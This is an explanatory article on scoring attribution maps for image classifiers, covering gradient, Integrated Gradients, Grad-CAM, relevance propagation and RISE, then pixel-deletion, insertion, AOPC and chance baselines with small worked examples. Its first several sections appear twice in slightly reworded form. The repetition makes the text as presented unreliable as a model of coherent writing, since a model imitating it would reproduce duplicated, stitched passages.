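# Pixel deletion, compactness and entropy as evaluation metrics for attribution maps of image classifiers

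## Attribution maps and why they are scored without a correct answer

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "goldfish" or "sheep". An attribution map gives each pixel a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a chosen output of the classifier, and is usually viewed as a heatmap over the image. Researchers have published dozens of methods for producing these maps, and two methods applied to the same image and network often highlight different pixels. To compare maps, many papers report one or more of three numbers: how fast the classifier's output falls as the highest-scored pixels are removed (the deletion score), how unequal the pixel scores are (the Gini index), and the entropy of their distribution.

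### What the classifier outputs

The last layer of a classification network produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits S into positive numbers that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

People read P_c, the softmax output for class c, as the probability of that class. P_c and the logit of class c can change separately. Suppose a network has three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.67. If a change to the image lowers the second logit from 1 to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84, even though its own logit is unchanged.

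*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) also treats the logit as the model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead uses the probability, both to build maps and to test them. An evaluation can therefore measure a different output from the one the map explains, so a paper should state which output it used at each step.

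### How the methods produce a map

An attribution method needs a model, an image and a class, and its map depends on the class. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of two birds for which a network gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%. Their map for "person" mostly highlighted the left bird.

Gradient maps score a pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues computed these scores for all pixels with a single backward pass through the network. Where the output has levelled off (saturation), the gradient is close to zero even for a pixel that matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a function of one pixel, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

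Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference image x′, typically all black (many papers call it the baseline), move in a straight line to the actual image x, and multiply the average gradient by the pixel's total change in value:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

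The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-pixel function above, Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of small grids ("feature maps") that record where in the image some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map of the last convolutional layer. It then sums the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and sets every negative result to zero. The result is a coarse grid, with 14 × 14 values for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

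*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron passes on the relevance it received, so the pixel scores add up to the output, though bias terms can absorb part of it.

Occlusion methods do not need access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output. A patch's score is the output with the patch visible minus the output with it covered. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once. It multiplies the image by many random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. *Explaining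 by Removing* (2020) interprets the formula the same way, if one ignores the smoothing of the mask edges.

### From raw output to one score per pixel

Turning an attribution method's output into a finished map involves a few choices that affect every later score, but papers often mention them only briefly.

A colour image has three values per pixel, so gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation begin with three scores per pixel. To pool these into one score, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude, while Gevaert and colleagues took the average. The choice of rule can change which pixels rank higher. If one pixel has the channel scores (5, −4, 0) and another has (2, 1, 0), summing or averaging ranks the second higher, because its sum is 3 and the first pixel's is 1. Taking the largest magnitude ranks the first higher, with 5 against 2. *Ground Truth Evaluation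 of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that the literature has no consensus on this step. Its experiments run ten pooling rules and report the best-performing rule for each method and metric. This gives every method its best score among the ten rules, but it also allows the pooling rule to be tuned to the metric.

The next choice is whether to rank pixels by signed score or by absolute value. In the relevance maps of *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, positive scores mark pixels that favour the class and negative scores mark pixels that contradict it. A strongly negative pixel comes last when ranked by signed score but may come first when ranked by absolute value. This would matter for Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a diabetic eye disease, which had negative scores inside the lesions and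 positive scores around the edge. Taking absolute values would remove this distinction. The choice doesn't arise with Grad-CAM, which has already discarded the negative values.

The choice between signed and absolute scores matters more for some attribution methods than for others. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, observed that Integrated Gradients produced substantial evidence both for and against the predicted class, whereas relevance propagation tended to produce fewer negative scores. The Gini index and the entropy, in the form used here, take absolute scores. Strictly speaking, an evaluation that removes pixels in signed order and then computes the Gini index on absolute scores tests two different arrays.

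Coarse maps also have to be enlarged to the size of the image. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 values, and an input image for VGG-16 has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so each value covers 256 pixels. Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. The ranking of pixels within each block then comes from the interpolation and carries no information about the network. RISE maps are also smooth, because Petsiuk and colleagues draw small random masks and enlarge them. They do this partly because masking pixels one by one can make the classifier's output change erratically.

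Many programs rescale a map to the range from 0 to 1 for display. Dividing by the maximum preserves the ratios between scores, but subtracting the minimum first changes them and can make a nearly flat map look high-contrast.

### Why no correct map exists

A classifier's accuracy is easy to measure against human labels, but nobody can label an image with its correct attribution scores. Samek and colleagues explain that an expert would first have to understand how the network decides, which is what the attribution map is supposed to reveal.

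Using human outlines of the object as the correct answer can penalise an accurate map. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate map highlights the road, which counts as an error because it lies outside the outline of the car.

Even complete knowledge of a function can leave the correct attribution open. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where x₁ is always the smaller value, and gives x₁ all the credit. Another method, Shapley–Shubik, changes the inputs from their reference values one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input changes second produces the entire rise, so each gets ½. Both answers add up to 1, and they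 acknowledge that a preference for one of them is "somewhat subjective". I would therefore not expect more data about a network to settle which attribution is correct.

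## Attribution maps and why they are scored without a correct answer

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "goldfish" or "sheep". An attribution map gives each pixel a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a chosen output of the classifier. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image. Researchers have published dozens of attribution methods for producing these maps, and two methods often highlight different pixels for the same image and network. To compare maps, many papers report one or more of three numbers: how fast the classifier's output falls as the highest-scored pixels are removed (the deletion score), how unequal the pixel scores are (the Gini index), and the entropy of their distribution.

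### What the classifier outputs

The last layer of a classification network produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits S into positive numbers that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

People read the softmax output P_c as the probability of class c, but P_c and the logit of class c can change separately. For example, if a network has three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.67. If a change to the image lowers only the second logit, to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84 even though its logit is still 2.

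Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because a class's probability can rise just when the scores of other classes fall. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, also treat the logit as the model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use the probability both to build a map and to test it. A map can therefore explain one quantity while its test measures another, so careful authors state which output they used at each step.

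### How the methods produce a map

An attribution method needs a model, an image and a class, and the choice of class matters. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of two birds in which a network also detected a person. Their map for "person" highlighted mostly the left bird.

Gradient maps score each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues computed these scores for all pixels with a single backward pass through the network. The weakness of gradient maps is that where the output has levelled off (saturation), the gradient is close to zero even for a pixel that matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

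Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference image x′, typically all black (many papers call it the baseline), move in a straight line to the actual image x, and multiply the average gradient by the pixel's total change in value:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

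The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which the paper calls completeness. For the saturating function above, Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of small grids ("feature maps") that show where in the image some pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map of the last convolutional layer, uses these averages as weights to sum the feature maps, and sets negative results to zero. The resulting map is a coarse grid of 14 × 14 values for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

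*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron passes on the relevance it received, so the pixel scores add up to the output, although bias terms can absorb part of it.

Occlusion methods do not need access to the network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and observed the classifier's output. A patch's score is the output with the patch visible minus the output with it covered. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once. It multiplies the image by many random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. *Explaining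 by Removing* (2020) interprets RISE's scores the same way, provided one ignores the smoothing of the mask edges.

### From raw output to one score per pixel

Between the method and the finished map lie a few choices that can change every later score.

A colour image has three values per pixel, so gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation initially give each pixel three scores. To combine them into one, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude, while Gevaert and colleagues took the average. The choice can change which pixel ranks higher. Suppose one pixel has the channel scores (5, −4, 0) and another has (2, 1, 0). The second ranks higher by sum (3 versus 1) or average, but the first ranks higher by largest magnitude (5 versus 2). *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that the literature has no consensus on this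 step. It therefore tries ten pooling rules and reports the best-performing rule for each method and metric. This shows every method at its best, but it also allows the pooling rule to be tuned to the metric.

The next choice is whether to rank pixels by signed score or by absolute value. In the relevance maps of *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, positive scores mark pixels that favour the class and negative scores mark pixels that contradict it. A strongly negative pixel therefore ranks last by signed score but may rank first by absolute value. In Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a diabetic eye disease, scores were negative inside the lesions and positive around the edge, and taking absolute values would remove that distinction. Grad-CAM maps don't require this choice because the method already discards negative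 values.

The sign of the scores matters more for some attribution methods than for others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports that Integrated Gradients produced substantial evidence both for and against the predicted class, whereas relevance propagation tended to produce fewer negative scores. The Gini index and entropy use absolute scores, so a paper that removes pixels in signed order and then computes the Gini index has, strictly speaking, evaluated two different arrays.

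Coarse maps also need enlarging. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 values, and an input image for VGG-16 has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so each value has to cover 256 pixels. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. The order of the pixels within such a block then comes from the interpolation and carries no information about the network. RISE maps are also smooth because they are built from small random masks that have been enlarged. Petsiuk and colleagues chose this design partly because masking pixels independently can make the classifier's output change erratically.

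Some methods also rescale the map to the range from 0 to 1 for display. Dividing by the maximum preserves the ratios between scores, but subtracting the minimum first changes them and can make a nearly flat map show strong contrast.

### Why no correct map exists

A classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because people have labelled the images, but nobody can write down an image's correct attribution scores. According to Samek and colleagues, an expert would first have to understand how the network decides, which is what the map should reveal.

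Petsiuk and colleagues argue against using human outlines of the object as the correct answer, because the network may rely on pixels outside the outline. If it recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, for example, an accurate map highlights the road, but comparing the map with the car's outline would count this as an error.

Knowing a function completely does not always determine the correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, which rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire rise to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, changes the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input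 changes second produces the entire rise, so each gets ½. Both attributions add up to 1, and the researchers concede that preferring one of them seems "somewhat subjective".

Experimenters can create a partial reference answer by constructing images in which they control where the objects are. Gevaert and colleagues describe a data set in which Yang and Kim pasted objects onto background scenes and trained a classifier to name either the object or the scene. Since the experimenters know where the object is, they know roughly where the relevant pixels should be. However, this gives them only a region, without a score for each pixel inside it, and the method does not work for an arbitrary network and photograph.

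### Four properties to test instead

Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of all empirical tests. In every test they could think of, a bad result might come from the artificial images the test creates, from a flaw in the model or from a flaw in the attribution method, and they saw no way to tell which. They turned instead to axioms, which are formal requirements such as completeness. But Gevaert and colleagues point out that several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still explain the same prediction differently. Most evaluations therefore measure some property that a good map ought to have, and four of these properties are easy to confuse.

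Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Concentration is how much of the attribution a few pixels hold. People value concentration because a map with a few strong spots is easier to read, but a concentrated map may not be faithful. For example, a map that puts all its attribution on one randomly chosen pixel is as concentrated as a map can be.

Localisation is how well a map agrees with a region that a human has marked. A common test, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scored pixel falls inside the box around the object. Sarpong and Commey warn that a map can match the human annotation perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model relies on something outside the box.

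Stability means that a small change to the image produces only a small change in the map. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a result by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can move the highlighted pixels without changing the prediction. Stability can be measured by the largest change in the map over all images within a fixed distance of the original, although a method that returned the same map for every image would score perfectly on this measure.

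Some evidence suggests that more faithful maps are not always easier to read. Samek and colleagues used the file size of the compressed heatmap as a rough measure of how much a viewer has to take in. On VGG-16, the average was about 700 bytes for occlusion, 1,800 for relevance propagation and 5,800 for Integrated Gradients. Yet when they removed the highest-scored pixels, the output fell fastest at first for Integrated Gradients, which had the most cluttered maps. File size is related to concentration but is not the same measure, though both depend only on the map.

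The deletion score tests faithfulness. The Gini index and the entropy measure concentration and are computed without running the classifier. None of the three measures localisation or stability.

### A four-pixel example

A classifier small enough to check by hand will serve for all the calculations that follow. It takes an image of four pixels and computes a single output,

f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

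Every pixel has the value 1, so the output is 10. Three maps compete to explain it.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Map B | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 100 |
| Map C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Map A is the natural answer. According to *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, each input to a linear model contributes its weight times its value, which here gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. The gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, relevance propagation, and setting one pixel at a time to zero all give the same numbers. Grad-CAM doesn't apply because the model has no convolutional layer. Even Map A depends on treating black as "absent". With a white reference image, all four contributions are zero, because every pixel in the reference is also 1 and the two images are identical.

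Map B contains the cubes of the scores in A, so it ranks the pixels in the same order but exaggerates the differences. Real methods can also agree on the order but differ in the spread. If RISE kept each pixel with probability ½ and skipped the smoothing, it would give every pixel its own weight plus half the total weight of the others, which comes to 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5. These scores keep the order of A but are much closer to equal.

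Map C assigns A's four numbers in reverse order and ranks the least important pixel first. The numbers still add up to 10, so the map would pass a completeness check.

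## How the pixel-deletion test works

The pixel-deletion test checks whether blacking out the pixels a map ranks highest lowers the classifier's output more than blacking out the same number of other pixels. It should if the map correctly ranks the pixels by how much the output depends on them. The test needs only the image, the finished map and repeated runs of the classifier, so it works with every attribution method.

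### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its output for the class that the map explains.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels in this order with some other value, such as black.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the output again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no original pixels remain, or until a chosen share has gone.
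6. Plot the outputs against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under this deletion curve.

The deletion score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so two maps with the same ranking get the same score even if their attribution values are distributed differently.

The test needs a rule for ordering pixels with equal scores. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a large part of its map can have the same score, and a sorting routine may then take those pixels from the top of the image to the bottom. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs avoids this.

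### From pixel flipping to AOPC

Bach, Binder and colleagues used an early form of the test in the 2015 paper that introduced relevance propagation. The pixels in their images had only two possible values, so they could remove a pixel by flipping it to the other value, which is why researchers still call the test pixel flipping. A colour pixel has no opposite value to flip to, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs by replacing small blocks of pixels with random values. They called this region perturbation.

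They summarised the curve by the area over it, the AOPC. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k removals and L the total number of removals, then

AOPC = ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩ / (L + 1)

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the data set. AOPC is the average fall in output, so higher is better. The term for k = 0 is always zero but still counts in the denominator.

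Samek and colleagues used AOPC to compare three attribution methods: gradients, relevance propagation, and the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus, which sends a signal backward through the network and discards negative values on the way. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, mostly pictures of objects, and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. For each ranking, they replaced the top 100 blocks of 9 × 9 pixels one after another, which changed 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the random replacement values.

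Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random order. The researchers attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on MIT Places, not SUN397, so its gradients may be unreliable there. Every method did worse relative to a random order on the scene collections than on ILSVRC2012. The researchers suggest that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so a good ranking has less advantage over a random one.

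All five researchers had also co-written the paper that introduced relevance propagation. They kept the method's settings from that paper, and they point out that the test does not use the rule that relevance scores add up to the output. Still, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

They also computed AOPC at successive stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. AOPC therefore depends on the classifier as well as the map, so it can rank attribution methods only when they all explain the same classifier.

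### The deletion and insertion scores of RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues made the form of the test that most later papers use. They remove pixels until the whole image is black, track the probability of the predicted class, and report the area under the curve. If y_k is the output after k of L equal batches, and trapezoids join neighbouring points, the area is

Deletion score = (1/L) Σ_{k=1}^{L} (y_{k−1} + y_k) / 2

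Lower is better. Dividing the result by the initial output y₀ gives a normalised area, which is easier to compare across images.

In the four-pixel example, black has the value 0, so removing a pixel subtracts its weight from the output.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 removals | Normalised area | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps A and B | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 6 |
| Map C | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 0.625 | 4 |
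| Random order, on average | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

For Map A the area is (5 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3.75, which is 0.375 of the initial output. The falls from the initial output are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, which average 6. No order of the four pixels gives a smaller area than Map A's or a larger one than Map C's.

Petsiuk and colleagues added a reverse test, insertion, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scored first. With a good map, the class probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. They compared RISE with Grad-CAM, with an occlusion method that slides a 64 × 64 patch over the image, and with LIME, which divides the image into patches of similar pixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

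| Method | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | VGG-16: deletion | VGG-16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are small. On VGG-16 it beats LIME on deletion by 0.0034, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also builds its maps from the class probabilities of partly blacked-out images, which is close to what the deletion test measures.

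Insertion scores are better on ResNet-50, the more accurate network, but all four deletion scores are lower, and therefore better, on VGG-16. The researchers remark that the scores are better on ResNet-50, which is true only of insertion. The deletion scores may be lower on VGG-16 because its output collapses sooner when pixels turn black, which would improve every map's score. A deletion score from one network is a poor guide to a score from another.

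Insertion adds information only when pixels interact. In the four-pixel example, restoring pixels to a black canvas in Map A's order gives outputs of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10. The normalised area is 0.625, exactly 1 minus Map A's deletion score. The two areas add up to 1 for any additive classifier whose output is zero on the black canvas.

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog from either of two eyes, so f = max(x₁, x₂). Deletion gives the outputs 1, 1, 0 and an area of 0.75, which looks poor. Insertion gives 0, 1, 1 and the same area, which looks good. If the classifier needs both eyes, f = min(x₁, x₂) and both areas are 0.25, so deletion looks good and insertion looks poor. These numbers are the same whichever pixel is ranked first. A poor deletion score can therefore come from duplicate evidence in the image, even when nothing is wrong with the map.

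### Most relevant first or least relevant first

Samek and colleagues named their order of removal "most relevant first", or MoRF. The opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), removes the lowest-scored pixels first. If the map is good, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. Under LeRF, Map A gives outputs of 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0 and an area of 0.625, which is also the area for the worst possible map under MoRF.

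If LeRF and insertion use the same replacement value, removing pixels from the bottom of the ranking produces the same images as inserting them from the top, in reverse order, so the areas under their curves are equal.

Papers use "pixel deletion" for removing either the least or the most relevant pixels first, and the order determines whether a higher or lower score is better. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present SEAMS in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve the classifier's output. Their main "pixel-deletion" comparison removes the least relevant pixels first, so higher is better, and SEAMS scores highest on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, at 68.1. Another table in the paper reports a deletion score of 0.257 from removing the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better.

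Reversing the order can also change the ranking of methods. Trędowicz and colleagues ran both orders on ViT-B/16 with the same images, the same maps and the same way of filling in removed pixels, by interpolation from their neighbours. Here are four of the ten methods they tested, including LeGrad and DAVE, two existing attribution methods:

| Method | MoRF area (lower is better) | LeRF area (higher is better) |
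|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 23.2 | 71.3 |
| SEAMS | 39.7 | 80.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.2 | 83.1 |
| DAVE | 64.7 | 76.7 |

LeGrad shares first place under MoRF but comes eighth under LeRF, while Integrated Gradients comes first under LeRF and sixth under MoRF. A map scores well under MoRF if it finds pixels whose removal does damage, and under LeRF if it finds pixels that the classifier can do without. When an image contains duplicate evidence, the pixels whose removal does damage can be quite different from the pixels that must stay. For example, removing one of the dog's eyes does no damage, but the other eye must then stay.

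Negative scores matter more under LeRF. If pixels are ranked by signed score, LeRF first removes those marked as evidence against the class. Trędowicz and colleagues observed that removing them can raise the class probability above its value for the intact image. Ranking by absolute value would put many of the same pixels near the top, so they would be removed last.

### Which output to track

The deletion curve can track the logit or the softmax probability, and the choice can greatly change its shape. Suppose the four-pixel classifier outputs a logit f for one class, and the only other class has a logit fixed at 0. The probability of the first class is then 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). As Map A removes pixels, the logit falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0, while the probability goes from 1.00 to 1.00, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. Removing the most important pixel lowers the logit by 40% but the probability by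 only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The area under the probability curve is 0.86 for Map A and 0.93 for Map C. The gap between the best and the worst possible ranking has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.07, because softmax is saturated for most of the curve.

With a stronger rival class, the probability saturates at the other end of the curve. If the rival's logit is 8, Map A's first removal lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, and the remaining three removals change it little. In a real network, the rival's logit also changes as pixels are removed, so the curve can fall even where the explained class's logit is unchanged.

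The logit avoids both problems but has no fixed scale, so an image with a large initial logit can dominate an average over many images. Dividing each curve by its starting value helps if that value is positive and not close to zero. The probability has a milder form of the same problem. If the classifier starts at a probability of 0.3, the deletion score will usually stay below 0.3 regardless of the map, so a set with many uncertain predictions yields misleadingly good scores. Trędowicz and colleagues include only images that the network classifies correctly, which removes some of these cases.

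Some researchers record when the decision changes instead of how far the output falls. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, tested relevance maps for the Fisher vector, an older type of image classifier. Along with the area over the curve, they reported how often the prediction score changed sign at some point during the removals. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report the share of the input they must black out before the predicted class changes. On ResNet-50 this was 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. Users can easily understand such a measure, but it ignores how the output behaves before and after the decision changes.

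### Step size and the length of the curve

Removing the pixels of a 224 × 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 additional classifier runs for each map, so researchers remove pixels in batches. Even with 100 blocks per image, the 2015 comparison needed about five million runs for each ranking on each collection (5,040 images × 100 blocks × 10 repeats).

Larger batches reduce the differences between maps because the order within a batch no longer matters. If the four-pixel test removes two pixels at a time, Map A gives 10, 3, 0 and an area of 0.40, and Map C gives 10, 7, 0 and an area of 0.60. The gap between their areas narrows from 0.25 to 0.20. With a single batch of four pixels, both maps score 0.50.

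If the normalised curve never rises, the trapezoid rule with m equal batches estimates the area to within 1/(2m). With 100 batches, the error is at most 0.005, which is small compared with most differences between methods, but not compared with RISE's lead over LIME on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues show that one can also estimate the area by averaging the outputs at randomly chosen points on the curve, since the expected value of this average is the full area.

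Equal batches fail when the evidence covers a tiny part of the image. In a microscope image of a billion pixels, for example, the relevant cells might cover 0.01% of the picture, or 100,000 pixels. If the test uses 100 equal batches, the first removes ten million pixels, so a map that ranks the cells in its top 0.01% gets the same curve as one that ranks them anywhere in its top 1%. Smaller batches alone would not help much, because on a linear axis the first 1% of removals can change the normalised area by at most 0.01.

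A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal width to each tenfold increase in the share removed. An axis from 0.0001% to 100% spans six such increases, and the range from 0.01% to 1% takes up a third of its width. The area now depends on where the axis starts, so scores are comparable only if they use the same starting point.

The AOPC also depends on when the removals stop. For Map A, it is 2 after one removal, 3.67 after two and 6 after all four, so values computed over different numbers of removals are not comparable. The 2015 comparison stopped after 15.7% of the image, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues remove all of it.

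Stopping early or late can also change which method scores best, because deletion curves can cross. In the later review by Samek and colleagues, the curve for Integrated Gradients fell quickly and then levelled off. In one of their examples, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog lost most of its class score once 10% of the pixels were deleted, although the dog was still plainly visible. They suggest that Integrated Gradients had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that the network recognises. The curve itself is worth printing because a single area value does not show this change in slope.

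### Comparison with chance level

A deletion score of 0.11 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random order would score on the same images. Removing random pixels also ruins a photograph, and a fragile network's output may collapse almost as quickly as it would with a good map. The comparisons in 2015 and in the later review both included a random order, and in the review all three attribution methods did much better than chance. The table in the RISE paper doesn't include a random order, so it shows which method did best but not how much better than chance any of them were.

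The random baseline needs many random orders, because a single order can score well or badly by luck. In the four-pixel example, Map A's order is one of 24 possible orders, so a random map has a 1 in 24 chance of tying with the best possible map. Averaging over many random orders gives the expected score of 0.5, and the standard deviation of their scores (0.07 here) shows how large a difference chance can produce.

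The pattern of the random pixels also matters. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only 10% of an image's pixels, filled in the rest by interpolation, and measured the probability that the transformer ViT-S/16 gave to the correct class. It was 58.8% when they chose the pixels with SEAMS, 51.6% when they scattered them at random, 28.3% when they used Integrated Gradients, and 13.5% when they kept a solid box in the centre of the image. Scattered pixels do well because interpolation can rebuild much of the picture from an even sample.

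Chance level depends on the shape of the random selection, so the test differs between a smooth map with a few large spots and a map of scattered dots. A fairer control for a smooth map would be an equally smooth random map, such as the same map shifted to a random position.

Variation between images adds further noise. In the LeRF comparison on ViT-B/16, SEAMS averaged 68.1 with a standard deviation of 14.3 across images, and DAVE averaged 61.9 with a standard deviation of 19.8. Because all methods explain the same images, the comparison should take the difference on each image and test whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero, as Trędowicz and colleagues do. If these differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval from 30 images would extend about 7 points to either side of the average, more than SEAMS's lead of 6.2. A small sample can easily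 be enough to show that a method beats chance but too small to show which of two good methods is better.

### When one ranking can be best at every step

The deletion test scores a map on a series of pixel sets, starting with the top pixel, then the top two, and so on. A map gives only one ranking, so each set contains the one before it. The map can be the best at every size only if the best sets are also nested in this way.

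Møller and colleagues give a condition under which the ranking with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of pixels of every size. Let T*_n be the set of n pixels that best preserves the output when all other pixels are removed. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is that T*_n is contained in T*_{n+1} for every n. Additive classifiers satisfy it. In the four-pixel example, the best single pixel is pixel 1, the best pair adds pixel 2, and the best three add pixel 3.

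Interactions between pixels can break it. Take three pixels, each with the value 1, and

f(x) = max(3x₁, 5x₂x₃)

The intact image gives 5. Pixel 1 is the best single pixel to keep, because it gives 3 on its own while pixels 2 and 3 each give 0. The best pair is pixels 2 and 3, which together give 5. That pair doesn't contain pixel 1, so no ranking is best at both sizes.

| Ranking | Insertion outputs | Insertion area | Deletion outputs | Deletion area |
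|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 0.57 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 0.57 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 0.37 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 0.37 |

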